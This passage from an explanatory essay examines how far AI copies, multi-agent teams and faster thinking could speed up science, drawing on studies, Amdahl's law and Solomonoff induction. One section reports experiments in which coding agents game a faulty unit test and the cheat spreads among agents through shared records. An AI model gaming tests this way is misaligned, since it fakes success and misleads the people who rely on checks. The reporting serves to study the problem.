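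Bloom and colleagues measure progress in percentage terms, which affects their result. Going from one billion transistors to two billion counts as no more progress than going from 1,000 to 2,000, so they admit that exponential growth may be getting harder to achieve, rather than ideas getting harder to find. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) go further in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. They followed the patents of American firms over 45 years and found that patents per unit of research spending were rising, while firms' growth had weakened for reasons that their patents did not explain. However, patents are a debatable measure of ideas, since firms can patent smaller ones.

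Neither study shows that researchers get in each other's way. If people make the easy discoveries first, a single immortal genius would also slow down, and machines that coordinated better than people would not find the remaining discoveries any easier.

Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, studied whether team size affects the kind of work people do. They scored more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects by how later work cited them. A paper counts as disruptive if later authors cite it without citing the older papers it built on. Suppose, of ten later papers, six cite only the new paper, two cite both it and its sources, and two cite only the sources. The score is then (6 − 2)/10, or 0.4. Scores range from −1, for a paper that only develops earlier work, to 1, for one that eclipses the work it built on.

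Disruption fell steadily as teams grew. Among papers by one author, 8.6 per cent were in the most disruptive 5 per cent, compared with 1.4 per cent of papers by teams of ten. The large teams were, however, 50 per cent more likely than average to produce a highly cited paper. The same scientist's papers also tended to be less disruptive when written with a larger team, so the decline is not explained only by unconventional people preferring to work alone. But teams are not assigned to projects at random. A project that needs fifty people and an expensive machine usually has a well-defined goal before it starts, which may be why it develops existing ideas.

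### Which costs would copies avoid?

Some of these problems arise because the members of a group are human. In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), Dwarkesh Patel argues that people who think about advanced AI focus too much on how clever a single system might be and too little on the advantages of being able to copy it. He is only 25 per cent sure that his account is roughly right.

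In his imagined firm, all the workers and managers are AI systems as capable as people. Training an expert engineer is expensive, but the firm pays only once and can then run a million copies with the same skills and judgement. It can also copy a whole team that works well together, or replace 30,000 middle managers with copies of the chief executive, which all have the same goals and can review every decision. A central system sends out specialised copies and later absorbs what they have learned. Copies pass their internal states to each other directly instead of putting them into words, so there is "approximately no miscommunication, ever again".

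Patel is probably right about training. Jones's inventors spend decades reaching the frontier, and Brooks's newcomers take up their colleagues' time, but a new copy starts with everything the original knew. There is also no obvious reason for copies to loaf. And a firm can stop copies when it no longer needs them, so it can use a large group for a short job.

The claim about miscommunication is weaker. An exact record of a colleague's work helps only someone who reads it, and a million copies form about 500 billion pairs. If each copy wrote one page a day, the central system would have to read a million pages a day and notice which ones are relevant to each other. It could do far more of this than a human director, but the work would still grow with the number of copies, so even this firm might need summaries. Patel himself suggests in a footnote that forcing copies to send short messages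 could be useful because it makes them work out what is important.

### Where more agents helped and where they hurt

Researchers have begun to measure these effects in teams of AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in many steps and can use tools such as a web browser. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with small teams in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. Single agents and teams had the same limit on total computation. In some teams the agents worked separately and a program combined their answers. In others they reported to a coordinator, discussed the task with each other, or did both. The table shows the share of tasks completed, averaged over the models.

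| Task | Single agent | Best team structure | Worst team structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | about 55% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | 35% | about 21% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 66% | about 56% |
| Fixing software faults | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Working at a computer's command line | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Making objects in the game Minecraft | 57% | 35% | 17% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents, because one can read a company's filings while another follows the news and a third studies its operations, and a coordinator can combine their findings. Making a stone wall in Minecraft is harder to divide, because the agent must look up the recipe, put the stone in place and craft the wall, and each step depends on the one before. One team had an agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, although every agent could already see the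 inventory. Only the third agent did anything necessary, and the messages between agents used computation that a single agent would have spent on the task.

Adding agents also tended to worsen results when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time, because there was less to gain and the agents still had to coordinate. Using a coordinator was the best arrangement for financial analysis and the worst for command-line work, so hierarchy is not a general solution for machines, just as it isn't for people.

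These results do not refute Patel. The teams had at most four agents, the models date from 2025, and the agents communicated in words. Most importantly, the budget was fixed, so the results show only whether dividing a given amount of computation among several agents is worthwhile. A firm that adds copies would normally add computation too.

Larger teams show a similar pattern. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), performance rose at first as agents were added, then declined. The amount of text the agents processed grew with the square of their number, as the number of pairs would suggest. In algebra and formal logic, the accuracy of one older model, Llama-3.1-70B, fell by 27 per cent when the number of agents rose from one to eight, as the agents' inconsistent reasoning interfered with each other's work.

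### Why copies share blind spots

The eleven people who were right 99 per cent of the time made unrelated mistakes, an advantage that copies of one system lack. The copies were trained on the same data and have the same internal settings. If the data contained a false claim about a drug, every copy may repeat it, and a vote among them would then be unanimous and wrong. Copies can still correct one another's random errors, because these don't all occur at the same point.

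A standard statistical formula shows how much related opinions are worth when we average them. If the errors of any two opinions have a correlation of r, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, then N opinions are worth N/(1 + (N − 1)r) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, ten opinions are worth 3.6 independent ones, a hundred are worth 4.8, and a million are worth 5. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a way to estimate from a small trial how many agents in a team contribute independent evidence, and whether the team will keep improving as it grows or has a hard ceiling of this kind.

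Human groups share errors too, especially when their members went to the same schools. A firm of AI systems could reduce the problem by using several different models, although models trained on much the same text will probably still share some mistakes. A better remedy is to check answers against something outside the group, such as an experiment or a test that a program must pass, though this works only if the check itself is sound.

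### How cheating spread between agents

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied what happens when it is not. He ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, and fixed each experiment's design and predictions in advance. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so every correct program failed it. They were told not to write code just to satisfy a particular test, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task honestly.

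Of the agents that worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then gave agents a shared record of their teammates' programs, in which an automatic system had marked each program as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 per cent also cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34 per cent of the agents that then saw them in the record still cheated, perhaps because the record included the method.

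Vaid planted one cheat in each network of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. In the next round 11 per cent of the agents cheated, and three rounds later 30 per cent did. When honest agents posted warnings, the figure stayed at 12 per cent. Warnings helped much less once the system had accepted a cheat. In a separate experiment with small teams, 82 per cent of agents still cheated after being warned.

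The experiments show that in groups that share exact records, a bad method can spread as easily as a good one. They don't test for shared blind spots, because the agents mostly behaved well until they saw someone else cheat. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and Vaid usually planted the first cheat. Models also differ a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time.

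Restarting agents seems to help them drop bad habits, whereas a human organisation cannot make its staff forget one overnight. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figure fell to 39 per cent.

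### Must large efforts be slow and wasteful?

Experience of large organisations is a reasonable guide to how a million AI copies would handle work that has to happen in a fixed order, and to checking, where the millionth copy may add almost nothing, but it is a poor guide to work that divides well. In the example of the late software project, five extra copies that needed no teaching would have halved the time from four weeks to two, if the work could be shared out evenly.

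A wasteful approach is also less likely to be slow for machines than for people. A company rarely puts a thousand engineers on a thousand different approaches to one problem, because nearly all of them would spend months on something that fails. A firm with enough computers could run a thousand copies of an AI for an afternoon, each trying a different approach, and keep the one result that worked. This would be extremely wasteful by human standards, but it could still be very fast.

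## What would faster thinking add?

A firm with a thousand copies of an AI can save time by trying many approaches at once. Extra copies help little when each step depends on the one before, and such work speeds up only if each copy thinks faster. Bostrom called a mind whose only advantage is faster thinking a speed superintelligence.

### Neurons and transistors

Nerve cells are slow compared with electronics. According to *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an article on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times a second, while the transistors in a computer chip can switch billions of times a second. Even a transistor that switches one billion times a second is ten million times as fast as those neurons. Some neurons fire several hundred times a second in short bursts, but the transistor is still more than a million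 times as fast.

Signals also travel more slowly through nerves than through cables. The fastest nerve fibres carry them at about 120 metres a second, so a signal takes roughly a millisecond to cross a brain. In that time, a signal in a cable covers about 200 kilometres. Two halves of a machine could be in neighbouring cities and still exchange signals about as quickly as the two sides of a brain.

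A machine would not necessarily think ten million times faster than a person, because a neuron combines signals from thousands of other cells before it fires, while a transistor only switches on or off. The article therefore assumes that a machine needs 1,000 switches in a row to do the work of one neural spike, which would make it 10,000 times faster. This is a rough estimate of what physics permits, and it leaves out the work of computing whether the neuron should fire. If that took another 9,000 switches in a row, the machine would be only 1,000 times faster.

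A machine can do independent steps simultaneously on separate transistors, so only the steps that must happen one after another add to the time a task takes. A person recognises a friend's face in about half a second, in which a neuron firing a hundred times a second fires only fifty times. The brain must therefore recognise the face in a few dozen sequential steps, each involving a great many neurons. That is a good reason to think that large speed-ups are possible in principle, although it doesn't show how to build the machine.

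### A language model's bits per second

In present AI systems, very little of the ten-million-fold advantage reaches the output. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words and average about four characters in English. Speeds vary with the model and the hardware, but 100 tokens a second is a reasonable round figure. The method that gave 10 bits a second for the expert typist then gives:

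100 tokens/s × 4 characters/token × 1 bit/character = 400 bits/s

So the model is 40 times faster than the typist. A chip that switches a billion times a second switches ten million times for every token, because the model has to carry out billions of calculations for each token, fetch the numbers for them from memory, and finish one token before it starts the next.

Throughput doesn't measure quality. A program that prints random letters produces 4.7 bits per letter and could easily exceed any language model's throughput, but its output would be meaningless. A novelist who writes 1,000 words in an eight-hour day produces about 0.2 bits a second. The model could write as many words in about 13 seconds, but a publisher might still prefer the novelist's.

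Faster thinking can sometimes produce better answers. Many models now write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and a faster model can try more approaches or check more of its work in the same time. This helps only if the model can find the right answer and recognise it. It may lack an ability that extra time can't replace, as a person with amusia lacks the ability to perceive music normally.

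### A year in 53 minutes

A mind running at 10,000 times human speed would do a year's thinking in about 53 minutes. To such a mind, a five-second wait for a person's answer would seem to last 14 hours, and a 12-hour experiment would seem to last nearly 14 years.

Marcus Hutter pointed out in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) that speed of thought is relative to the surroundings. If someone sped up a whole society of simulated minds together with its virtual world, the inhabitants would notice no change, because their clocks, colleagues and laboratories would speed up too. They could tell only by looking outside, where the rest of the universe would seem almost at a standstill. Outsiders would see a century of the society's history pass every four days.

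A mathematician could do nearly all their work in such a world, but a chemist who wanted to know how a real substance behaves would have to wait for experiments on it.

### Amdahl's law

The computer designer Gene Amdahl worked out in 1967 how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster. The same reasoning applies to any project:

S = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent thinking, s is how many times faster the thinking becomes, and S is how many times faster the whole project goes. Suppose a project takes ten months, nine of thinking and one of waiting for experiments, so p is 0.9. At 10,000 times human speed, the nine months of thinking shrink to about 39 minutes, but the month of waiting remains, so the project goes ten times faster. Thinking at a million times human speed would save only about another 39 minutes.

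| Share of the work that is thinking | Whole project, if thinking is 10 times faster | Whole project, if thinking is 10,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times faster | 2 times faster |
| 90% | 5.3 times faster | 10 times faster |
| 99% | 9.2 times faster | 99 times faster |
| 99.9% | 9.9 times faster | 909 times faster |

Whether waiting takes up 1 per cent of the project or 0.1 per cent makes little difference to how quickly a thinker ten times faster can finish it, but it almost entirely determines how quickly a thinker 10,000 times faster can.

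When p is small, even an improvement can have almost no overall effect. *Superintelligence 6*, a later part of the reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, gives a hypothetical example in which Google makes its search engine 10 per cent faster to use. If Google's staff spend 0.5 per cent of their working hours searching, they save 0.05 per cent of their time.

Amdahl's law assumes that the project has the same steps whoever does it. A fast thinker might find a way to do it with less waiting, and the debate about faster minds is largely about how often that would be possible.

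### Do experiments set the pace?

Kelly thinks that most of the time would go to waiting for data. He uses "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. In his view, nobody could work out how cells age just by reading and thinking about the existing literature, because the necessary data do not exist yet. Biologists have to get them from living cells, and faster thinking would not speed up the cells' metabolism. He also says that physicists 1,000 times smarter would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

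The claim about physicists is too strong, since a better theory can come from old data. But Kelly's main conclusion is only that greater intelligence would not bring instant progress, and he accepts that AI will significantly accelerate discovery. A tenfold acceleration would be consistent with both points, and it would fit a century of research into a decade.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, arrived at roughly that figure for biology in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), where he suggested that AI might achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10. Economists ask how much more a farm would produce with one extra worker, and the answer depends on how much land the farm has. Amodei proposed asking a similar question about the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much more a project would achieve with a little more intelligence and everything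 else unchanged. The other limits he listed include data, the speed of the physical world, and the consent of people and institutions, though he expected intelligence to find ways around some of them over time.

### Ways to wait less

Choosing better experiments can save time. Suppose that one of 1,000 genes causes a disease, and each experiment takes a week. Testing the genes one at a time would take about 500 weeks on average, or nearly ten years. If each experiment can test half the remaining genes together, ten experiments are enough, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The project then takes ten weeks, even though each experiment still takes a week.

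An AI can come up with thousands of ideas, and a laboratory can't test them all, so choosing well among them is already a practical problem. In *Google on how AI will extend researchers* (Buntz, 2025), Annalisa Pawlosky, who works on a Google system that proposes scientific hypotheses, says the constraint is starting to shift from running experiments to deciding which ones to run.

A laboratory with enough equipment could also test all 1,000 genes at once and finish in a week without any clever choices. Drug developers have begun to work somewhat like this. Inc. Russia describes several projects from a report by Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Claude designed about 35,000 antibodies in a month for Divergence Labs, a food allergy company. In the first tests, 20 of them could remove from immune cells a molecule that triggers allergic reactions, and three did so better than a standard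 drug. At another company, BigHat Biosciences, Claude suggested changes to two antibody fragments, and an automated laboratory made and tested about 1,010 versions in ten weeks.

Most of this work has not reached human patients, and the later stages are harder to run in parallel. The founder of Mithril Medicine, a company with no other staff, used Claude to organise work at 11 outside laboratories and went from an idea to promising results in mice in under 18 months. Human trials cannot start before the end of 2028. A trial that measures five-year survival must follow patients for five years, however many it enrols.

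Simulations could replace some experiments. Kelly objects that a simulation runs faster than the real thing only because it leaves something out, and that someone still has to test it against reality at real-world speed. He is right on both points, but many omissions are harmless. Astronomers can calculate centuries of planetary motion in seconds because a planet's colour has no effect on its orbit. But nobody yet knows which details of a human cell are safe to ignore. Simulation should therefore help most in subjects people already understand fairly well, and less where they most need experiments.

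A fast mind could also build better instruments. It could shorten the design of a collider from years to hours, or perhaps find a way to answer the same question with a smaller machine. But construction would still take time, because concrete takes weeks to reach full strength and parts have to be made and delivered. Robots could speed up construction, although someone would have to build them first. This reply has less evidence behind it than the others.

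Institutions are slow partly because of the evidence they have to judge. Amodei argued that many clinical trials take a long time because the drugs barely work. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect, so testing a drug that works twice as well takes about a quarter as many. Better drugs would therefore get through the same rules faster. Delays that exist for other reasons, such as giving local people time to object to a building, would not get shorter.

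### What scientists reported in 2026

Scientists who already use AI expect it to speed up discovery. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied 1,819 academic scientists enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers. In a survey, 98 per cent of respondents expected AI to raise the rate of discovery in their field. The most common reason was that research tasks would take less time. But Liao and colleagues caution that faster work on some tasks may add little to overall progress if other essential tasks remain bottlenecks.

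Amdahl's law supports the caution. If AI produces hypotheses faster than laboratories can test them, untested ones will pile up. The survey recorded only scientists' expectations, so it can't show whether this is happening. A longer backlog would not prove that science had gained little, because a scientist who can pick the best five hypotheses out of a hundred may learn more from five experiments than one who has only five to choose from.

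How much AI could help also depends on the subject. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analysed 207,000 research sessions. According to Radar Digital (2026), the study estimates that AI could eventually increase scientific output up to sixteenfold, but that current technology roughly doubles it in computational fields, and that laboratory work limits the gains in biology and chemistry. If Amdahl's law applied exactly, a sixteenfold gain would require AI to speed up at least 94 per cent of the work.

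Scientists currently use AI mainly for text. Liao and colleagues found that reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's research messages to ChatGPT. Both this study and Anthropic's come from companies that sell the AI they studied.

### When the experiment is a computation

Some experiments run entirely on computers, so faster hardware speeds them up too. Tech Times' *Gemini for Science Launches With Peer-Reviewed Benchmarks* (2026) describes a Google system that writes and scores thousands of versions of a scientific program in parallel. The system produced 14 models for forecasting COVID-19 hospital admissions that did better than the combined forecast of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

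Research on AI is also of this kind, which matters for Good's idea of machines that design better machines. Researchers test an idea by training a model with it, which takes computing power, or compute. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, although he also thinks better algorithms have contributed most to recent progress. The two views are compatible because researchers find a good algorithm by testing many worse ones.

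Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Labour includes the work of both people and AI. If labour grows 10,000-fold and compute stays the same, progress becomes about 160 times faster. Amdahl's law with p = 0.9 gives a speedup of only about ten times. The results differ because Amdahl's law sets a maximum, whereas in Greenblatt's formula more thinking can always make up for some of the missing experiments. That seems plausible for modest changes, since a researcher with more time can plan each test more carefully, but there are no data on increases anywhere near 10,000-fold.

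The best evidence so far comes from an 11-week investigation at Anthropic, described in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff who used the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. But the models' scores on standard tests had been rising only 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025.

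The two figures cover different periods, and the first rests on informal polls and interviews, so they do not measure the effect of a bottleneck precisely. Under Greenblatt's formula, a twelvefold increase in labour would produce roughly a fourfold increase in progress, even with no extra compute. The staff may have overestimated their gains, or the latest gains may not yet have shown up in finished models.

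Even the figure of 1.9 is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half, because Anthropic had good reason to give its more productive researchers more compute as well. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

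People are another source of delay. Anthropic's AI agents spend around 80 per cent of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. If the agents did their own part instantly, a typical session would still be only 1.25 times faster. Employees can run several agents at once, so the waiting matters less. Anthropic could also let agents continue without approval, which would save far more time than faster chips, but mistakes would spread further before anyone noticed them.

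## How much could be inferred from little evidence?

A mind that thinks 10,000 times as fast as a person would still have to wait for experiments, so it would gain a lot if it needed fewer of them. Some writers think a superintelligence could work out the laws of physics from a few frames of video. Others reply that a video of everyday objects doesn't contain the necessary information.

### Evidence in bits

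Singling out one of a billion equally likely hypotheses takes about 30 bits, because 2³⁰ is slightly more than a billion. A webcam frame of 640 by 480 pixels, at 24 bits per pixel, holds about 7.4 million bits. If every bit halved the number of hypotheses, a single frame could settle almost any question.

Most of those bits don't do this. Neighbouring pixels on a red apple have nearly the same colour, so many of the bits repeat information already in others. Some bits are new but irrelevant to how gravity works, such as those recording the pattern of speckles on the skin.

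To measure relevant evidence, we can compare how well two hypotheses predict the data:

evidence for A over B = log₂(probability of the data if A is true / probability of the data if B is true)

Suppose a coin is either fair or has two heads. Each time it lands heads, the two-headed hypothesis gains one bit of evidence, because it gave that result a probability of 1 and the fair hypothesis gave it ½. Ten heads in a row give 10 bits, or odds of 1,024 to 1. But data give 0 bits if both hypotheses assign them the same probability, so even a billion heads would not help anyone decide which of two factories made a two-headed coin.

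### A message in the stars

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008, on the website Read the Sequences) is about how much a civilisation could extract from very little data. In a world where the average IQ is 140 by our standards, stars begin to change brightness, one every second. Each becomes either 256 times brighter or dimmer, so each change carries one bit.

Within 96 bits, astronomers notice that the signal comes in similar groups of 32 bits. After nearly five hours it begins to roughly repeat, which suggests a grid with 512 groups in each row. It stops after seven weeks and 4,194,304 bits, or about half a megabyte. Researchers study this one picture for ten years, and two theories survive. One is that the picture is a flat projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, and the other is that it encodes a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to fixed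 rules.

A second picture arrives, and its first 128 bits are strong evidence against the automaton. Some of the objects have moved, so physicists can guess at laws of motion. The third picture shows how the movement is changing and forces them to revise those laws. The fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expected. Much later, they discover that the senders are not very intelligent and are probably running the human world as a simulation. The humans outwit them in three of the senders' days, which is half a billion years for the humans.

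Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near using his evidence efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence connected to a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple. It might still rank Newton's theory higher, but Einstein's would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration". He says it might think of the theory from the first frame if it saw a bent blade of grass.

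He accepts that inference has a limit, since one new bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, and repeating it adds nothing. But he thinks people wrongly assume that the limit must be close to what humans achieve. He compares it to the power of a supernova, which is also limited but still far too great for a flame-retardant suit to protect against.

The story illustrates the claim but is weak evidence for it, because its author decided how much the pictures would reveal. It is also more modest than the claim about the apple, since a planet full of Einsteins works for ten years and still needs new data to choose between two theories.

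### Solomonoff induction

The theoretical limit Yudkowsky has in mind is Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. It uses every program that could have produced the data so far. Each program gets a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in binary digits, like the environments in Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. The method then judges how likely each continuation of the data is by adding up the weights of the programs that predict it.

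Rathmanner and Hutter's *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) traces Solomonoff induction to two old principles. Epicurus advised keeping every theory that fits the evidence, and Occam's razor favours the simplest. Someone who walks past houses numbered 1, 2 and 3 expects the next to be 4, but it would be 5 if the street used 1 followed by the prime numbers. Solomonoff induction keeps both possibilities. If the program for the primes is 10 binary digits longer than the program for counting, it gets about a thousandth as much weight, but it would replace the counting program if the next house were number 5.

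The method learns quickly if the process behind the data is simple. Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, gives Solomonoff's result for sequences of ones and zeros:

Σ E[(ξ − μ)²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) · K(μ)

- μ is the true probability that the next digit is a one, given everything so far.
- ξ (xi) is the probability that Solomonoff induction gives it.
- E is the average over all the sequences that the true process could produce, and Σ adds up the squared errors for every digit, without end.
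- K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for the true process. The full result also allows for a constant that depends on the programming language.

Since ln 2 / 2 is about 0.35, the total squared error for a process with a 1,000-digit program is limited to about 350, however long the sequence runs. A prediction of 60 per cent when the truth is 50 per cent adds 0.01 to that total, so on average at most about 35,000 predictions can be off by that much. A single webcam frame has 200 times as many bits. If the process involves no chance, a similar limit applies to the total probability given to wrong digits. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, give this limit as the program's length times ln 2, or about 700 for 1,000 digits, plus a constant.

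These results make Yudkowsky's optimism understandable, but they don't establish his claim about the apple. The true process behind a video includes the apple, the light, the room and the camera as well as the laws of physics, so the program that describes it is far longer than the laws alone. The bound is also about predicting the data, and if two theories predict the same pixels, Solomonoff induction can predict perfectly without ever identifying which is true.

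No computer can run the method exactly, for the same reason that none can calculate a Legg–Hutter score: no general procedure can tell whether a program that has produced no output ever will. A computer can run more and more programs for longer and longer, and its estimate of the total weight of those that fit the data will rise towards the right value, but it can't tell how close the estimate is. Brute force is impractical even for a crude version. There are about 10³⁰ programs of exactly 100 binary digits, and testing a billion a second would take 40 trillion years. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) opens with a remark by Solomonoff that the method could still serve as a "gold standard". A real superintelligence would need ways to find good hypotheses without trying them all.

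### What three frames of an apple contain

The most detailed reply to Yudkowsky is a 2023 essay by a computational physicist who writes as titotal. Titotal grants that a superintelligence could learn a good deal from the first few frames. If the apple has turned slightly between two frames, the shift in its markings suggests that it is a solid, three-dimensional object. A third frame can show that its speed is changing. After that, new frames quickly become less informative. If the apple is accelerating steadily, the twenty-first frame adds almost nothing to the first twenty.

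But many theories predict a steady acceleration. The ground might pull on everything with a constant force, or the camera might be inside an accelerating rocket. Newton's theory that all masses attract each other requires an off-screen object about 10²⁵ times as heavy as the apple, so it is not the simplest explanation to someone who has never heard of the Earth.

Filming two apples would not help, because their gravitational attraction is too weak to see. Under Newton's law, two 100-gram apples half a metre apart would each move about a billionth of a metre towards the other in ten seconds. (titotal's figure is ten times smaller, but the conclusion is the same.) A gentle breeze would push them several billion times as hard. Henry Cavendish needed heavy lead balls, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts when he measured gravitational attraction in a laboratory in the 1790s.

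Telling Einstein's theory from Newton's is harder still. At the Earth's surface, their predictions differ by roughly GM/(rc²), or about 7 parts in 10 billion, where G is the gravitational constant, M and r are the Earth's mass and radius, and c is the speed of light. Three frames from an ordinary webcam cover a fifteenth of a second, in which a dropped apple falls 2.2 centimetres. Relativity changes that distance by about 15 trillionths of a metre, less than a fifth of the width of a hydrogen atom. If the picture is a metre wide, each pixel covers 1.6 millimetres, 100 million times the size of that change.

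Averaging many measurements reduces random errors, but only in proportion to the square root of their number. A 100-million-fold improvement would take 10¹⁶ measurements, or over ten million years of filming. Even a perfect camera would probably not be enough, because an observer who doesn't know the Earth's mass could explain the tiny difference by assuming the Earth is slightly heavier.

Astronomers found evidence for general relativity in two very small effects. Mercury's orbit shifts about 43 arcseconds, or roughly a hundredth of a degree, more per century than Newton's theory predicts (titotal quotes an older figure of 38 arcseconds). Starlight that grazes the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds, and astronomers had to photograph a solar eclipse to detect the bending.

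titotal takes Yudkowsky to mean that the superintelligence would consider general relativity fairly likely. Yudkowsky's words also allow a weaker reading, in which the theory is merely on its list. That is more plausible. A mind with enough mathematics could invent the equations, and Einstein himself started from the idea that a falling apple looks the same in an accelerating rocket as it does on Earth.

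But on this reading the apple contributes very little. Solomonoff induction would give each theory a starting weight based on its length. If Einstein's theory took 50 more binary digits to write than Newton's, it would start out about a quadrillion times less probable, and if it were shorter, it would start out more probable. Physicists can argue about which is simpler, but the frames would barely change the ratio between the two probabilities. titotal's own pictures of an apple and some grass show the risk of inferring physical laws from images, because both were computer graphics made by software that contained neither theory.

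### Unused evidence and missing evidence

titotal accepts that an AI given everything humans know could have found the laws of physics far faster than humans did, and that no real AI would be confined to two or three frames. The useful question in practice is whether the evidence for an answer is already in the available data. If it is, a better mind may find it. If it is absent, someone has to make a new observation, and intelligence helps only in choosing and building the right experiment.

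Medical scans can contain evidence that specialists miss. Researchers led by the Mayo Clinic collected abdominal scans from 219 people who later developed pancreatic cancer. Radiologists had originally found no cancer in any of these scans, according to International Business Times' *AI Spots Hidden Signs of Pancreatic Cancer Years Before Diagnosis*. The researchers trained an AI system called REDMOD on some of them and on scans from people who did not develop the disease. REDMOD looks for 40 features, including faint patterns in the texture of the pancreas.

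HealthDay's *AI Model IDs Pancreatic Ductal Adenocarcinoma at Prediagnostic Stage* (2026) reports a test of the AI model REDMOD on new scans from 493 people, 63 of whom later developed pancreatic cancer. REDMOD identified 73 per cent of those 63, a median of 475 days before diagnosis, while radiologists who examined the same scans identified 38.9 per cent. For scans taken more than two years before diagnosis, REDMOD identified 68 per cent and the radiologists 23 per cent.

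But each scan provides only weak evidence. In a separate group of 539 people, REDMOD correctly cleared about 81 per cent, so it would raise a false alarm for nearly one healthy person in five. An alarm is about four times as likely for a future patient as for a healthy person, so it provides about 2 bits of evidence. If one person in 500 were going to develop the disease, it would take about 9 bits to make cancer as likely as not. After an alarm from REDMOD, the chance would still be under 1 per cent.

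A system can also find more cancers just by raising more alarms, so a higher detection rate alone does not prove that it reads scans better. Another system, PANDA, looks for pancreatic cancer on scans taken without contrast dye. *Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer*, a 2026 review, reports that PANDA found more of the cancers than the average radiologist did and raised fewer false alarms. Extra alarms therefore cannot explain its higher detection rate. The review found no evidence yet that such systems help patients live longer.

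REDMOD missed 27 per cent of the future patients. Some of their scans may contain signs that a better system would find, and others may contain none, because the disease had not yet changed the pancreas. Nobody can tell which scans are which from the failure alone. With the apple, we can calculate that the evidence is too faint because we already know both theories, but we lack that knowledge for most open questions.

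### How many examples do people and AI need?

Researchers measure how efficiently a person or system learns by counting the attempts it needs at something new. Older AI systems did badly on this measure. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared 32 people with several kinds of AI on simple video games whose rules the players had to discover. Programs that learned each game from scratch by trial and error needed orders of magnitude more experience than people. Eight recent language models, which reason in words before they act, usually took about as many steps as people to win a level for the first time.

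The models still won fewer levels than people, who solved 75 per cent. The best model solved 65 per cent and the worst 11 per cent. People also made better use of a win. The next time they beat the same level, they typically needed 32 steps, while the models needed 45 to 88. The models often repeated their first winning route exactly, even when they had described a shorter one in their written reasoning.

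A system designed to infer rules can match people or do slightly better. In *Language and Experience* (2025), as in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) and similar tests, players saw each game for the first time. They had ten lives per game. The typical person solved nine of the ten games, while a program that chose its actions partly for what they would reveal solved all ten. One game required players to try combinations of objects. A quarter of the people did this systematically and were about as efficient as the program, while another 40 per cent solved fewer than two of the four levels.

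Language models have since improved a great deal. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, scored by how many actions a player takes compared with people. A system that needs 100 actions where a person needs 10 scores 1 per cent, because the formula squares the ratio. When the test came out in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1 per cent, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September, GPT-6 Astra was using fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of the levels.

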